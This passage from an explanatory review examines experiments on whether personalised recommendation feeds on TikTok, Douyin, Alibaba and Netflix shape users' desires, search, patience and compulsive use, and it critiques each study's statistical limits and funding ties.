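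Personalisation therefore increases use, at least on this platform. But this is little evidence about desire, because people may stop scrolling sooner when the feed is worse even if they are as keen to watch clips as before. A worse feed could also increase use. If someone wants to see ten clips she likes before bed, and the share she likes falls from one in four to one in ten, she will have to go through about 100 clips instead of 40.

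Kalra also looked at which users cut back. The study focused on "toxic" posts, which Google's Perspective software scored as rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The fifth of users who had seen the highest proportion of toxic posts before the trial viewed 23 per cent fewer posts of all kinds once their feeds became random. In a later survey, they reported spending more time on other platforms. They seem to have still wanted much the same things and looked for them elsewhere.

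The fifth of users who had seen the lowest proportion did not cut back, although their feeds also changed a lot. Kalra suggests that they came mainly for "good morning" messages and other greetings to forward on WhatsApp, and could not easily find these on other apps. Use of a feed depends partly on what else is available, so a fall in use is a poor measure of how much people want what the feed offers.

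The fall in enjoyment that Dekker and colleagues found is more informative, because it suggests that personalisation had made the feed better. If personalisation only made people compulsive, switching it off should have reduced use and left enjoyment about the same. Participants also had more control over their use with personalisation off, which suggests that it had made the feed harder to stop using. Both could be true of the same feed, as they could of the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example.

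Masciantonio and Gugushvili examined harm more directly. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use, roughly meaning use that people struggle to control or that disrupts the rest of their lives. It had no measurable effect on mental health or affective polarisation, the dislike of political opponents. Unlike Dekker and colleagues, they had a parallel control group, so the passage of time alone cannot explain the reduction. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who switched off an algorithm with a bad reputation may have expected to feel less hooked.

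The null results do not rule out small effects. If the 612 participants formed two equal groups, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a difference half that size. Some participants may also have dropped out. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2025 conference talk given while the trial was still running, reported a sample of 700. If people who disliked the unpersonalised feed were more likely to leave, the results would make switching off look easier than it is.

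The same researchers surveyed 500 people in the United States. Those with more personalised feeds thought that TikTok's algorithm responded better to their preferences, and people who thought so tended to feel better. In the trial, people found the algorithm less responsive after personalisation was switched off, but their mental health did not measurably change. The results differ perhaps because people who feel better rate their feeds more favourably, or because two weeks was too short for any harm to appear.

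### Searching again

Users in Kalra's trial searched more when their feeds became random. This fits the first step of the hypothesis, that anticipation removes the need to search, and suggests that people who have had a personalised feed can still look for what they want. But posts that users had searched for made up only 0.01 per cent of all the posts they viewed, or about one post every three years for someone who views about 250 a month. Even a large percentage rise from that level would leave people doing almost no searching.

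Zhu and Wang's students reported a much bigger change. They said they had actively sought out 40.5 per cent of the content they consumed in the first week without their usual feeds, and 75.2 per cent in the second. But the researchers had told them to use subscriptions and direct searches, and paid a bonus to those who mostly complied. The rise therefore shows that students could follow the instructions, but not whether they would have searched as much on their own.

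Each day, the students rated from 1 to 5 how overwhelmed they felt when deciding what to read or watch. The average rating fell from 3.8 in the first week to 2.1 in the second, after a peak on the third day. Franklin and colleagues' framework predicts something like this, since under it practice makes an activity easier. If personalised feeds had weakened these students' ability to choose for themselves, most of that ability seems to have returned within two weeks. The ratings may also have fallen because the students settled into a routine, such as checking the same four channels every evening.

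The students' sense of autonomy changed in an unusual way. Zhu and Wang measured it with five statements about how students felt when discovering new content, such as "I feel my choices express who I really am". The averages below are out of 5.

| Group | Before | Day 7 | Day 14 | A week after the usual feed returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the usual feed | 3.65 | 3.28 | 3.92 | 3.72 |
| With the usual feed | 3.60 | 3.62 | 3.65 | 3.63 |

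In the two-week trial, students felt less autonomous one week after personalisation was switched off but more autonomous by day 14, so stopping after a week would have led to the opposite conclusion. Dekker and colleagues tested the less personalised feed for only a week, so the loss of enjoyment they found might also have faded as people got used to the feed. The students' higher score on day 14 might also not have lasted into a second month.

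Zhu and Wang recruited 250 students, turned away 18 who did not qualify, and excluded another 32 from their analysis for withdrawing or failing to comply. The students who found the change hardest were probably the most likely to give up. If 16 of the 32 had been assigned to go without their usual feeds and would have scored 2.5 on day 14, including them would lower that group's average from 3.92 to about 3.72, barely above the other group's 3.65. To avoid this problem, researchers usually try to measure everyone they assigned to a group, including those who ignored the instructions.

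### Whether the effects last

If personalisation changes what people want, some effect of removing it should last after the usual feed returns. If it only makes the feed more entertaining, people should soon go back to their old habits.

The changes in Zhu and Wang's students mostly reversed after the trial. The researchers scored the variety of the students' content using a list of 24 categories. The average score rose from 2.14 to 2.48 during the trial, equivalent to going from eight or nine equally common categories to twelve. A week after the students resumed their usual feeds, it had fallen to 2.22, or about nine categories, and their sense of autonomy had also returned most of the way to where it began. Variety apparently depended on the feed, and two weeks without personalisation left the students with little lasting taste for the extra categories.

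Kalra's users kept their tastes even while their feeds were random. They saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts in the first month, but shared only 20 per cent fewer, and became more likely to share each one they saw. To estimate how far the feed influences what people share, Kalra used a model in which:

Toxic share of what a user passes on = (toxic share of her feed)^0.16 × (her own taste for toxic posts)^0.84

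Suppose a user's taste and her feed are both 10 per cent toxic, so that 10 per cent of what she shares is toxic too. Under the formula, halving the toxic content in her feed to 5 per cent reduces the toxic content in what she shares only to about 9 per cent (0.05^0.16 × 0.10^0.84).

This is much less movement than the simple drift rule for clips and lectures would produce. But Kalra's model assumes that underlying tastes are fixed, so its close fit to the data cannot prove that they are. The survey gives some independent support, because the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable after the nearly eleven-month trial. With more than 8,000 respondents, Kalra could rule out differences as small as five percentage points. However, many users had cut down on the app, so they may not have seen many random posts. Political opinions may also be more stable than a taste for pottery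 clips.

Gao and colleagues looked for lasting effects on Douyin use. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) describes a first round with a target of about 75 people in each of three groups. For four weeks in the early summer of 2022, one group stayed logged out of Douyin, another stayed off it, and the third carried on as usual. The researchers summarised early results in a talk, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*.

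After the four weeks, people who had logged out used Douyin less than the control group. They also thought worse of it and rated themselves as more efficient at work or study. Those who had stayed off Douyin entirely did not significantly change their later use, and their mental health was worse. The researchers found no change in cognitive ability or opinion polarisation in either group. The summary gives no effect sizes.

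The fall in later use could reflect a change in desire, or it could reflect out-of-date recommendations. The recommender collects no new data about someone while she is logged out, so when she returns it may offer clips based on what she watched a month earlier. She might then watch less because the clips suit her less well, even if her desire to watch has not changed.

The people who stayed off Douyin provide a rough check on whether out-of-date recommendations alone explain the drop in use, because their accounts were idle for just as long. If they did, this group should have cut back too. Its use did not significantly change, which suggests that watching an unpersonalised Douyin for four weeks had some effect of its own. Perhaps people learned to expect less from the app and were slow to notice that it had improved again. The comparison is weak, though, because a trial with 75 people in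 each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.46 standard deviations or larger. Those who abstained may have cut back by too little for the trial to detect.

The rise in self-rated efficiency is the closest any of these trials has come to finding that motivation improves outside the feed. If personalised feeds cause apathy, people who switch them off should get more done, but they could also get more done because watching less gives them more time. Participants knew they had given up the algorithm, and many people believe short videos waste their time, so they may have expected to become more efficient and rated themselves accordingly.

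The researchers also listed eight main outcomes for the 2022 round, including creativity and reading ability. If the intervention had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would reach statistical significance. They registered the trial in late July, about a month after the four weeks had ended, so the registration cannot show which outcomes they had considered most important beforehand.

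*A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) describes a second, larger round that began in December 2024. The target was 250 people per group, enough to detect effects of about 0.25 standard deviations. A program checked eight times a day whether participants were logged in, and participants sent in a weekly record of their time on every app. They earned 10 yuan for each week they followed the rules. The researchers planned to track everyone's use for another four weeks and to ask whether Douyin's recommendations had got worse. The answers would help test whether stale recommendations explain a fall in use.

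In the second round, participants also rated whether they were spending more or less time than before on life away from the phone: reading, exercise, hobbies such as cooking, and friends and family. They might report more time on some activities and less on others if their desire had been redirected, or more time on most of them if they were recovering from apathy. But the ratings cover only time, so they cannot distinguish someone who has become keener on cooking from someone who just has more free time. The registry entry lists no results for this round.

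The Douyin trials are limited in what they can show about everyday life, because people who switch personalisation off for money may differ from those who would do it unprompted. In a related trial, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) planned to tell some of 1,200 Douyin users that switching personalisation off could curb overuse, and then see who switched it off. They expected some people to switch it back on and planned to ask questions that would help explain why. For instance, someone might have underestimated how much she would miss her old feed, or might regret the decision only when she is bored and wants a good clip at once.

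### Patience

Someone who wants a thing effortfully will wait for it, and economists have well-developed ways of measuring how long people will wait for money. In Gao and colleagues' questionnaire, people imagine receiving 10,000 yuan today. They can postpone any part of it for a year and earn 10 per cent on that part. Someone who postpones 4,000 yuan gets 6,000 now and 4,400 in a year. A less patient person might postpone only 1,000. In a second question, both dates are a year later, and people who postpone more in that version are giving special weight to having money now.

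Patience was a minor outcome in Gao and colleagues' trial but the main outcome in Gong and colleagues' trial. Li, one of Gong's colleagues, explains in the talk *The impact of algorithmic recommendation on patience* why the effect could go either way. People used to have to search before they could watch, and a feed that supplies relevant videos instantly may leave them less used to waiting. But a constant supply of enjoyable videos may put them in a good mood, which could make them more patient.

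The team ran two kinds of experiment at Chinese universities. In the laboratory, about 300 students were to browse short videos for the same length of time, half of them with recommendations turned off, so viewing time could not explain a difference between the groups. They were then to answer questions about choosing between money now and money later. In the field, about 200 students were to take part for four weeks, with a third of them turning recommendations off. They answered similar questions before, during and after the trial.

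Men became more patient with recommendations off, while women showed no significant change. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to men's preference for highly stimulating videos. If they are right, the harm comes more from what the feed shows than from its ability to predict what people want, and a feed full of lectures might not make men less patient. The evidence on what students watched came from only one of the universities in the laboratory experiment.

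The difference between men and women is uncertain, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. In the invented example below, the last column shows each effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the effect's uncertainty. By convention, a ratio above about 2 counts as significant.

| | Increase in patience | Standard error | Ratio |
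|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Women | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Difference between them | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.1 |

The effect is significant for men and not for women, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. To claim that men and women respond differently, researchers need to test that difference. Neither Li's summary nor the registry entry reports such a test or the size of the effect in either group.

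Splitting the sample also creates more opportunities for a false positive. If researchers split a sample in two in five different ways, such as by gender, age or heavy and light use, and tested each half, they would run ten tests. Even if recommendations had no effect on anyone, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests were independent. Researchers can guard against this by registering in advance which groups they will compare. Gong and colleagues collected their data between 2021 and 2023 but registered the trial in May 2025, with a summary that already included the result for men. The entry lists patience by gender as a secondary outcome, but it does not show whether they had planned that comparison from the start.

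They may well have done, and a pattern that appeared in both the laboratory and the field would be harder to attribute to chance. But the field groups are small. If half of the 200 students were men, only about 33 men had recommendations turned off. A trial of that size would reliably detect only effects of around 0.6 standard deviations or more, and would probably exaggerate any smaller real effect that reached significance. A new trial that specified the comparison in advance would provide better evidence than further analysis of the same data.

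Patience is also an imperfect measure of effortful wanting. A person could wait a year for extra money because she has a goal it would help her reach, or because there is nothing she particularly wants to buy. Someone with severe apathy might therefore score as very patient.

### Separating personalisation from screen time

When people switch personalisation off, they usually watch less, so any benefit could come from the extra hours. *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation* (2025), a trial led by Gong, is designed to separate the two. The researchers planned to recruit about 900 undergraduates and assign them at random to one of four groups for the four weeks before their final exams:

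- no change
- recommendations off
- a compulsory time limit on apps
- recommendations off and a time limit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that students attend 70 per cent of their classes with no restrictions, 76 per cent with recommendations off, and 76 per cent with the time limit alone. If students with both restrictions also attended 76 per cent, switching recommendations off would have added nothing to the effect of the limit, and it probably worked by saving time. If they attended 82 per cent, it would have added six points, which would suggest that it did more than save time. That inference could be wrong, because students with both restrictions might stop watching well before they reached the limit, and so save more time than those with the limit alone.

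The researchers planned to take several outcomes from university records, including attendance and grades, which is an advantage over asking people how efficient they feel. Going to a nine o'clock lecture takes some effort, and a student who has lost interest in most things will probably go to fewer of them. But students also skip lectures because they were up late, and the trial measures sleep too. If students slept more and went to more classes, it would be hard to tell whether they were more motivated or just less tired.

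The team registered this trial in October 2025, before it was due to begin, so readers can compare the eventual results with the plan. They also planned to ask Android users for weekly screenshots of their screen time, but iPhone users for just one at the end, to see whether being watched changes how people behave. The registry entry lists no results.

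## Experiments and records from the platforms

Most of the trials that switched personalisation off relied on a few hundred volunteers who knew what had changed. A platform can change its recommendations for half a million people without telling them, and it records everything they do in the app. These records cover clicks, plays, purchases and time spent, but they don't measure effort or regret. The companies also have a stake in the results, so it matters who carried out each study.

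### Searching when recommendations get worse

On one day in the summer of 2019, the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose the products on some customers' home pages. The software recommended popular products instead. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares these customers with others whose home pages stayed personalised, 555,800 people in all. The number of different products recommended dropped from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where one of the researchers teaches. Customers clicked on 4.5 per cent of the personalised recommendations but only 1.1 per cent of the popular products.

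Customers without personalised home pages also searched more. They viewed 7 per cent more products in search results and bought 6.4 per cent more through search. Some of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have searched that day. The table shows how far search made up for the home page's losses, averaged over all customers.

| | Lost from recommendations | Gained through search | Share made up |
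|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | 39.0 | 8.5 | 22% |
| Clicks | 4.4 | 0.3 | 7% |
| Spending (units not stated) | 1.11 | 0.58 | 53% |

Search recovered much more of the spending than of the browsing, perhaps because people took the trouble to search for things they meant to buy and did not miss the rest enough to look for it.

This supports the first step of the hypothesis, that anticipation replaces some searching. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, a separate field experiment in online retail, also found that shoppers used recommendations in place of a website's other search tools. But Alibaba's customers started searching again within a day of losing their personalised home pages, so they had not lost the ability. Typing "winter coat" takes little effort, though, and someone who needs a coat has a good reason to do it. A one-day experiment also cannot show whether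 years of recommendations had made these customers search less than they otherwise would have.

Recommendations can also prompt people to search. The impersonal home page showed more than four times as many groceries and household goods as the personalised one, because these appeal to almost everyone. Customers then viewed 26 per cent more of them in search results. Views of clothes fell by 91 per cent on the home page, while views of clothes through search rose by 9 per cent.

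Yuan and colleagues explain the two increases differently. In their account, shoppers who already wanted clothes had to find them another way, so they typed longer, more specific queries. Other shoppers noticed a cushion on the home page, newly wanted one, and typed general queries. If so, recommendations changed what shoppers wanted and made them search more. However, the same pattern would appear if the home page had only reminded people of things they already needed, such as bin bags.

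One of the four researchers worked for Alibaba. The published version of *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* and a companion paper on the same customers, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, both acknowledge Chinese state research funding. The companion paper presents the experiment as a simulation of strict data regulation and reports a very sharp fall in sales, a result that a company facing such regulation would probably be glad to publicise.

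### Variety on Netflix

Netflix subscribers in the United States can choose from about 7,000 titles and can search for any of them by name. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled the choices of two million of these subscribers to estimate how much their viewing depends on recommendations. In the model, a subscriber watches one title or nothing each day. A title's appeal depends on the subscriber's viewing history and increases if Netflix recommends it.

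The model predicts that engagement would fall by 16 per cent if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12 per cent if it recommended whatever was popular, and by 4 per cent if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. The 16 per cent fall is well below the 35 per cent fall in viewing time that Kalra found with random feeds. The two measures differ, and Netflix subscribers can also search for a film they have heard of or continue a series, since the model does not change the "continue watching" row.

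The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly showed people more or fewer Netflix titles from particular categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between categories had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of modest changes to the home page. A wholly random page would be a much bigger change, and Netflix did not give anyone random recommendations for this study.

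Zielnicki and colleagues also used the model to ask why people so often watch what Netflix recommends to them. Suppose an average subscriber has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a certain documentary on a day when Netflix does not recommend it. The other numbers below follow from the proportions in the paper.

| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average subscriber | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
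| Subscriber whom Netflix would choose | 16 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 |

The gap to explain is between a 1 in 1,000 and a 30 in 1,000 chance of watching. About half of this gap (51.3 per cent) arises because Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch anyway. Mere exposure, the two extra chances in 1,000 that anyone would get from seeing the recommendation, accounts for 6.8 per cent. The remaining 41.9 per cent comes from what the researchers call targeting, which means that a recommendation has a much larger effect on the people Netflix chooses than it would on the average subscriber.

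These results suggest that a recommender works mainly by finding people who are already inclined to watch, which counts against the idea that it can make anyone want anything. But the model infers that inclination from people's viewing history, much of which Netflix recommended. If three years of recommendations had given someone a taste for true crime, the model would count that taste as an inclination she already had.

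A later study tested the effects of improving recommendations. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze its recommender for some subscribers and kept updating it for others. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results for 8.56 million people.

The concentration of viewing on a few titles can be measured by squaring each title's share of all plays and adding up the squares. If four titles have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the plays, the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. With the updated recommender, this measure fell by 1.2 per cent for plays and 5.7 per cent for recommendations. In the example, a fall of 1.2 per cent would result if the most popular title lost about 0.6 percentage points of its share to the least popular one.

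The change was small but towards variety. The gains went mostly to moderately popular titles, while the most obscure half of the catalogue hardly benefited. Each subscriber also played 1.2 per cent more different titles on average. In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, by contrast, Amazon customers who followed recommendations converged on the same products. The two results are compatible because both groups of Netflix subscribers had personalised recommendations throughout, so the experiment measured the effect of two months of improvements to a mature system, not the effect of personalisation compared with none.

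People came to rely on the recommender slightly more. The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5 per cent, and total viewing time rose by 0.37 per cent. Subscribers gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings, but the proportion of titles they rated positively fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suspect that people were less keen on the extra titles. Compulsion would increase watching more than liking, but the difference here is tiny, and subscribers also found more titles they liked.

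Netflix employed all six of these researchers during the project. Five of the six researchers behind the earlier model were also employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

### Recommending what people are curious about

Curiosity is a form of wanting, and a recommender can try to provoke it. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, start from a psychological theory that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. They turn this into a score based on three quantities, all calculated from a person's viewing history:

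- g is the gap, or how far the item is from what she seems to know already.
- f is the context, a number from 0 to 1 that rises with how much she has watched on closely related subjects.
- τ is the size of gap she is used to, with recent viewing counting most.

Curiosity = f × exp(−(g − τ(1 − f))² / 2σ²)

The remaining symbol, σ, sets how quickly curiosity fades on either side of its peak. For example, a viewer who has seen a fair amount about Roman history might have τ = 4, σ = 1.2 and f = 0.5. She is most curious about a lecture at a gap of 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, which scores 0.5. A lecture at a gap of 4 scores only about 0.12, because it is too far from anything she knows. If she learned more and f rose to 0.8, her peak would move to a gap of 0.8, since experts are drawn to finer distinctions. If she had no related knowledge, every lecture would score zero, because she could not tell what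 she was missing.

To check the score, Li and Tuzhilin asked 283 people how curious they were about a series of recommended films. The answers correlated with the formula's predictions at about 0.6. The researchers then tested a recommender that added the curiosity score to the usual prediction of relevance. The test ran for a month in 2021 on a large Asian video platform with 516,201 users, some of whom got the new recommender while the rest kept the existing system.

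The new recommender produced 2.75 more clicks and 1.97 more completed videos for every 100 recommendations. The paper also reports 0.71 extra minutes of viewing per recommendation, or 71 minutes per 100, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The average video lasted about three minutes, so 2.75 extra clicks should add only about 8 minutes. The rest would have to come from people choosing much longer videos or watching more of the ones they would have clicked on anyway.

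The effect was larger for people with longer viewing histories. This is the opposite of what one might expect if heavy use dulled curiosity, though people who watch a lot may have been more curious to begin with. The new system's effect on clicks was nearly 14 percentage points lower among users over 60 than among those who had not given their age.

The experiment shows that a feed can attract people by leaving them something to find out, but not that they will make an effort to find it out, because the recommender both creates the gap in their knowledge and lets them fill it with one click. The formula is also based on the assumption that curiosity does not depend on how useful the missing information is, so the name of a celebrity's pet could score as highly as the causes of a war. A better test of effortful wanting would be whether people later searched for more on the subject themselves,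 but the platform measured only clicks and viewing. The two researchers work at universities, and the platform has since adopted their system.

### The sleep reminders that kept people up

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users. It stopped doing this for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

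The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of the users in the campaign with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the campaign users spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app late at night and 2.18 per cent more overall. After it ended, their total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight weeks.

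These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. Only 18 per cent of the campaign group saw one, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign.

Their explanation is that the campaign helped the recommender discover a taste that users already had. The process has four steps:

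1. The recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, so it rarely shows her any.
2. She has few chances to watch them, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.
3. The campaign puts a celebrity in her feed, and she watches.
4. The recommender learns from this and goes on showing her similar videos after the campaign ends.

This differs from creating a taste. If a feed starts showing a woman clips of a comedian she has always enjoyed, what she wants has not changed. If she had been indifferent to him and grew fond of him after seeing thirty clips, that would be a preference shift. The distinction also affects what would happen if the clips disappeared, since a woman who had always liked him might go and look for him.

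Luo and colleagues have some evidence for discovery. After the campaign, the recommender showed more videos of the kinds that celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games and anime, and fewer about books or current affairs. Viewing of live broadcasts, which a different part of the app supplies, did not change, though it probably would have risen if the reminders had simply made people fonder of the platform.

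But the changes in the feed look too small to explain so large an effect. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03 to about 2.06 per cent of recommended videos during the campaign, and was at about 2.04 per cent afterwards. Even if the whole rise occurred among the people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, celebrity entertainment would have made up only about 2.2 per cent of the videos recommended to them. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category, because people became more likely to watch what it showed them in almost every category. That could equally mean that the people had changed, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully exclude a general increase in users' willingness to engage.

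They also report that celebrity recommendations increased most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, the group about whom the recommender had the most to learn. However, the differences between this group and the rest were within the margin of error.

Habit is another possible explanation, since someone who stays up until three for a week may find it harder to fall asleep at midnight the week after. By the seventh week after the campaign, the researchers could no longer detect a rise in total use, but late-night use was still up. If a taste for celebrities were the cause, use should also have been up at other times, such as lunchtime, unless the recommender had learned to cater to that taste only at night.

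Whichever explanation is right, nobody knows whether the extra viewing was good for users, because the platform did not measure how well they slept or whether they were glad to have stayed up. The platform ran the campaign itself and would not tell the researchers at Washington University in St. Louis how much it had boosted the clips.

### A changed taste or a better guess

Records from individual users have the same problem, and they also lack a control group. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024) paid 347 people to share the viewing histories that TikTok must provide on request under European law. The researchers work at universities and research institutes, so TikTok did not control the analysis. The histories cover 9.2 million views between July 2020 and February 2022, when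 TikTok was newer and many people were spending more time at home.

Average viewing on TikTok rose from about 29 minutes on the first day to more than 50 minutes after 120 days of use. This rise does not establish that the feed made people want more of it, because the researchers recruited only people who were still using TikTok and so missed anyone who had got bored and left. The average also excluded days when a person did not open the app, so someone who went from 30 minutes every day to 50 minutes every other day would appear to be watching more, although her total had fallen.

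Only 26 per cent of participants had histories that reached day 120, which could have distorted the trend if heavy users had longer histories. Zannettou and colleagues repeated the analysis with only that 26 per cent and found the same pattern.

The proportion of videos that participants finished stayed at around 45 per cent. It should have risen if TikTok had simply become better at guessing what they liked. Their appetite may have grown while the guesses stayed equally good. Alternatively, the guesses may have improved while participants became pickier or TikTok started showing them longer videos. The histories contain only 13,282 searches, about one for every 700 videos viewed, but do not record how much participants looked for things before they joined.

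Zielnicki and colleagues explain that economists have long struggled to tell whether people's past choices change their later ones, or whether both reflect a taste they already had. A recommender makes this harder because it changes what people can choose from at the same time. Suppose a feed shows a woman 2 pottery clips in every 100 in January and 10 in every 100 in June. The table gives three explanations, with invented numbers.

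| What happened | Share she watched of the pottery clips in her feed | Share she would have watched of pottery clips chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| The feed noticed that she already liked pottery | 30%, then 30% | 30%, then 30% |
| The feed learned which pottery clips she likes | 10%, then 30% | 10%, then 10% |
| She came to like pottery more | 10%, then 30% | 10%, then 30% |

An ordinary log contains only the middle column, where the second and third explanations look identical. More data of the same kind would not help, because the feed never shows her the clips that the recommender predicts she will skip. Randomly assigning people to different feeds does not solve the problem either. The sleep-reminder experiment was randomised, so it shows that the campaign caused people to watch more, but not whether the recommender or the viewers had changed.

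A platform could fill in the last column by adding a few clips, drawn at random from chosen categories, to everyone's feed and counting how many people watched them in January and in June. It would also need a control group whose feeds did not fill up with pottery, because people's interests change anyway. The random clips would change each feed very little. The platform in the sleep-reminder experiment shows the average user about 400 videos a day, so four random clips would make up 1 per cent of them.

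## Whether people use feeds more than they want to

A platform's records show how long people watch, but not how long they meant to. If feeds are compulsive, people should often watch for longer than they would have chosen in advance. Many say they do. In a 2020 survey of 1,933 American smartphone users, 42 per cent thought they used their phones the right amount, and almost everyone else thought they used them too much. But complaining about one's phone requires no sacrifice, so economists have looked for people who will give something up to use it less.

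### Payments and limits

The survey was part of an experiment in *Digital Addiction* by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021). They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something now increases demand for it later, and a self-control problem, in which people consume more than they would have chosen beforehand. Either can occur alone. A daily runner may be glad of her habit, and someone who overeats once a year at a wedding has a self-control problem without a habit.

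Participants installed an Android app, Phone Dashboard, that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up an average of 153 minutes a day. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. In weeks 1 to 3, everyone used their phones as usual.
2. At the start of week 4, a random 60 per cent gained the option of setting daily time limits, which they kept until the end. In a separate draw, a random quarter learned that they could later earn money by using the six apps less.
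3. In weeks 7 to 9, that quarter received $50 for each hour by which their average daily use fell below a benchmark. Over 20 days, this comes to $2.50 for each hour given up.
4. In weeks 10 to 15, the payments had ended, but Phone Dashboard went on recording.

The table shows how much less the payment group used the six apps than people who had no payment.

| Period | Reduction in minutes a day |
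|---|---|
| Weeks 4–6, before the payment | 5 |
| Weeks 7–9, during the payment | 56 |
| Weeks 10–12 | 19 |
| Weeks 13–15 | 12 |

Use was still 12 minutes lower in the last three weeks, after the payments had stopped. If people had no habit, it should have returned to normal immediately, so using the apps less had apparently made people want them less. The experiment does not show why. Participants may have responded less to cues, lost touch with people online or found something better to do, and in the last case their desire would have been redirected.

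Participants correctly predicted that the reduction would last, so they seem to have known about the habit. Yet they barely cut down in weeks 4 to 6, even though doing so would have made the later payment easier to earn.

People gave up 39 per cent of their use for $2.50 an hour, so much of it cannot have mattered greatly to them. This is also evidence against the most alarming accounts of compulsive use.

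The study used the limits to test self-control. Participants chose a daily maximum for each app, and any change took effect the next day. When they reached an app's limit, the app closed. Depending on a random draw, they could then extend the limit immediately, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

Someone has a reason to set such a limit if she expects to be tempted tomorrow to do something she disapproves of today. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, except that she can do something about the temptation in advance. A person who always sticks to her plans gains nothing from a limit, and it might even cut her off when she has a good reason to continue.

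Nobody paid the people with this option to set limits, but 89 per cent of them at some point set one tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 per cent still had one in the final three weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

The limits they had planned would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but people often extended the limits. About 12 of the 22 minutes they did cut went to other apps on the same phone. Participants' own estimates suggest that another four went to the same six apps on other devices, which would leave a total fall of only about six minutes. The 12 minutes count as a failure if someone swapped Facebook for a game she also regrets, but perhaps not if she swapped it for a podcast.

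### From a sixth of use to a third

Allcott and colleagues' best-known result is that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of use. This is about twice the measured effect of the limits because it includes an estimate of how much further use would fall if people's habits had time to weaken.

In their model, past use builds up a "habit stock" that fades over time:

Next period's stock = 0.30 × (this period's stock + this period's use)

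Each extra minute of stock adds about 1.15 minutes to daily use. The researchers calculated both numbers from how quickly the effect of the payments faded. If someone permanently cut her use by one minute a day, her stock would eventually settle 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 minutes lower, which would reduce her use by a further 0.43 × 1.15 = 0.49 minutes. That reduction would lower the stock again, and so on. The limits initially reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, so the long-run effect is:

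24.3 + (0.49 × 24.3) + (0.49² × 24.3) + … = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

This is 31 per cent of 153 minutes. Without habit, the figure would be about 16 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is cautious because people often overrode them. It also assumes that habits fade at a steady rate, and that they weaken in the same way whether a person cuts down for money or because of a limit. The last assumption is doubtful. If it were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note this conflict and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. Most of their alternative calculations give figures above 31 per cent, but the experiment supports the 16 per cent figure much more directly.

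In their June policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stand by the estimate of 31 per cent and conclude that many people are addicted to social media. They also stress how much people differ. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 60 minutes for 32 per cent.

The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread so widely, and TikTok was not among the six apps. The surveys also guided participants through choosing limits, and simply offering the feature would probably have had less effect. However, giving more weight to groups under-represented in the sample raises the estimate.

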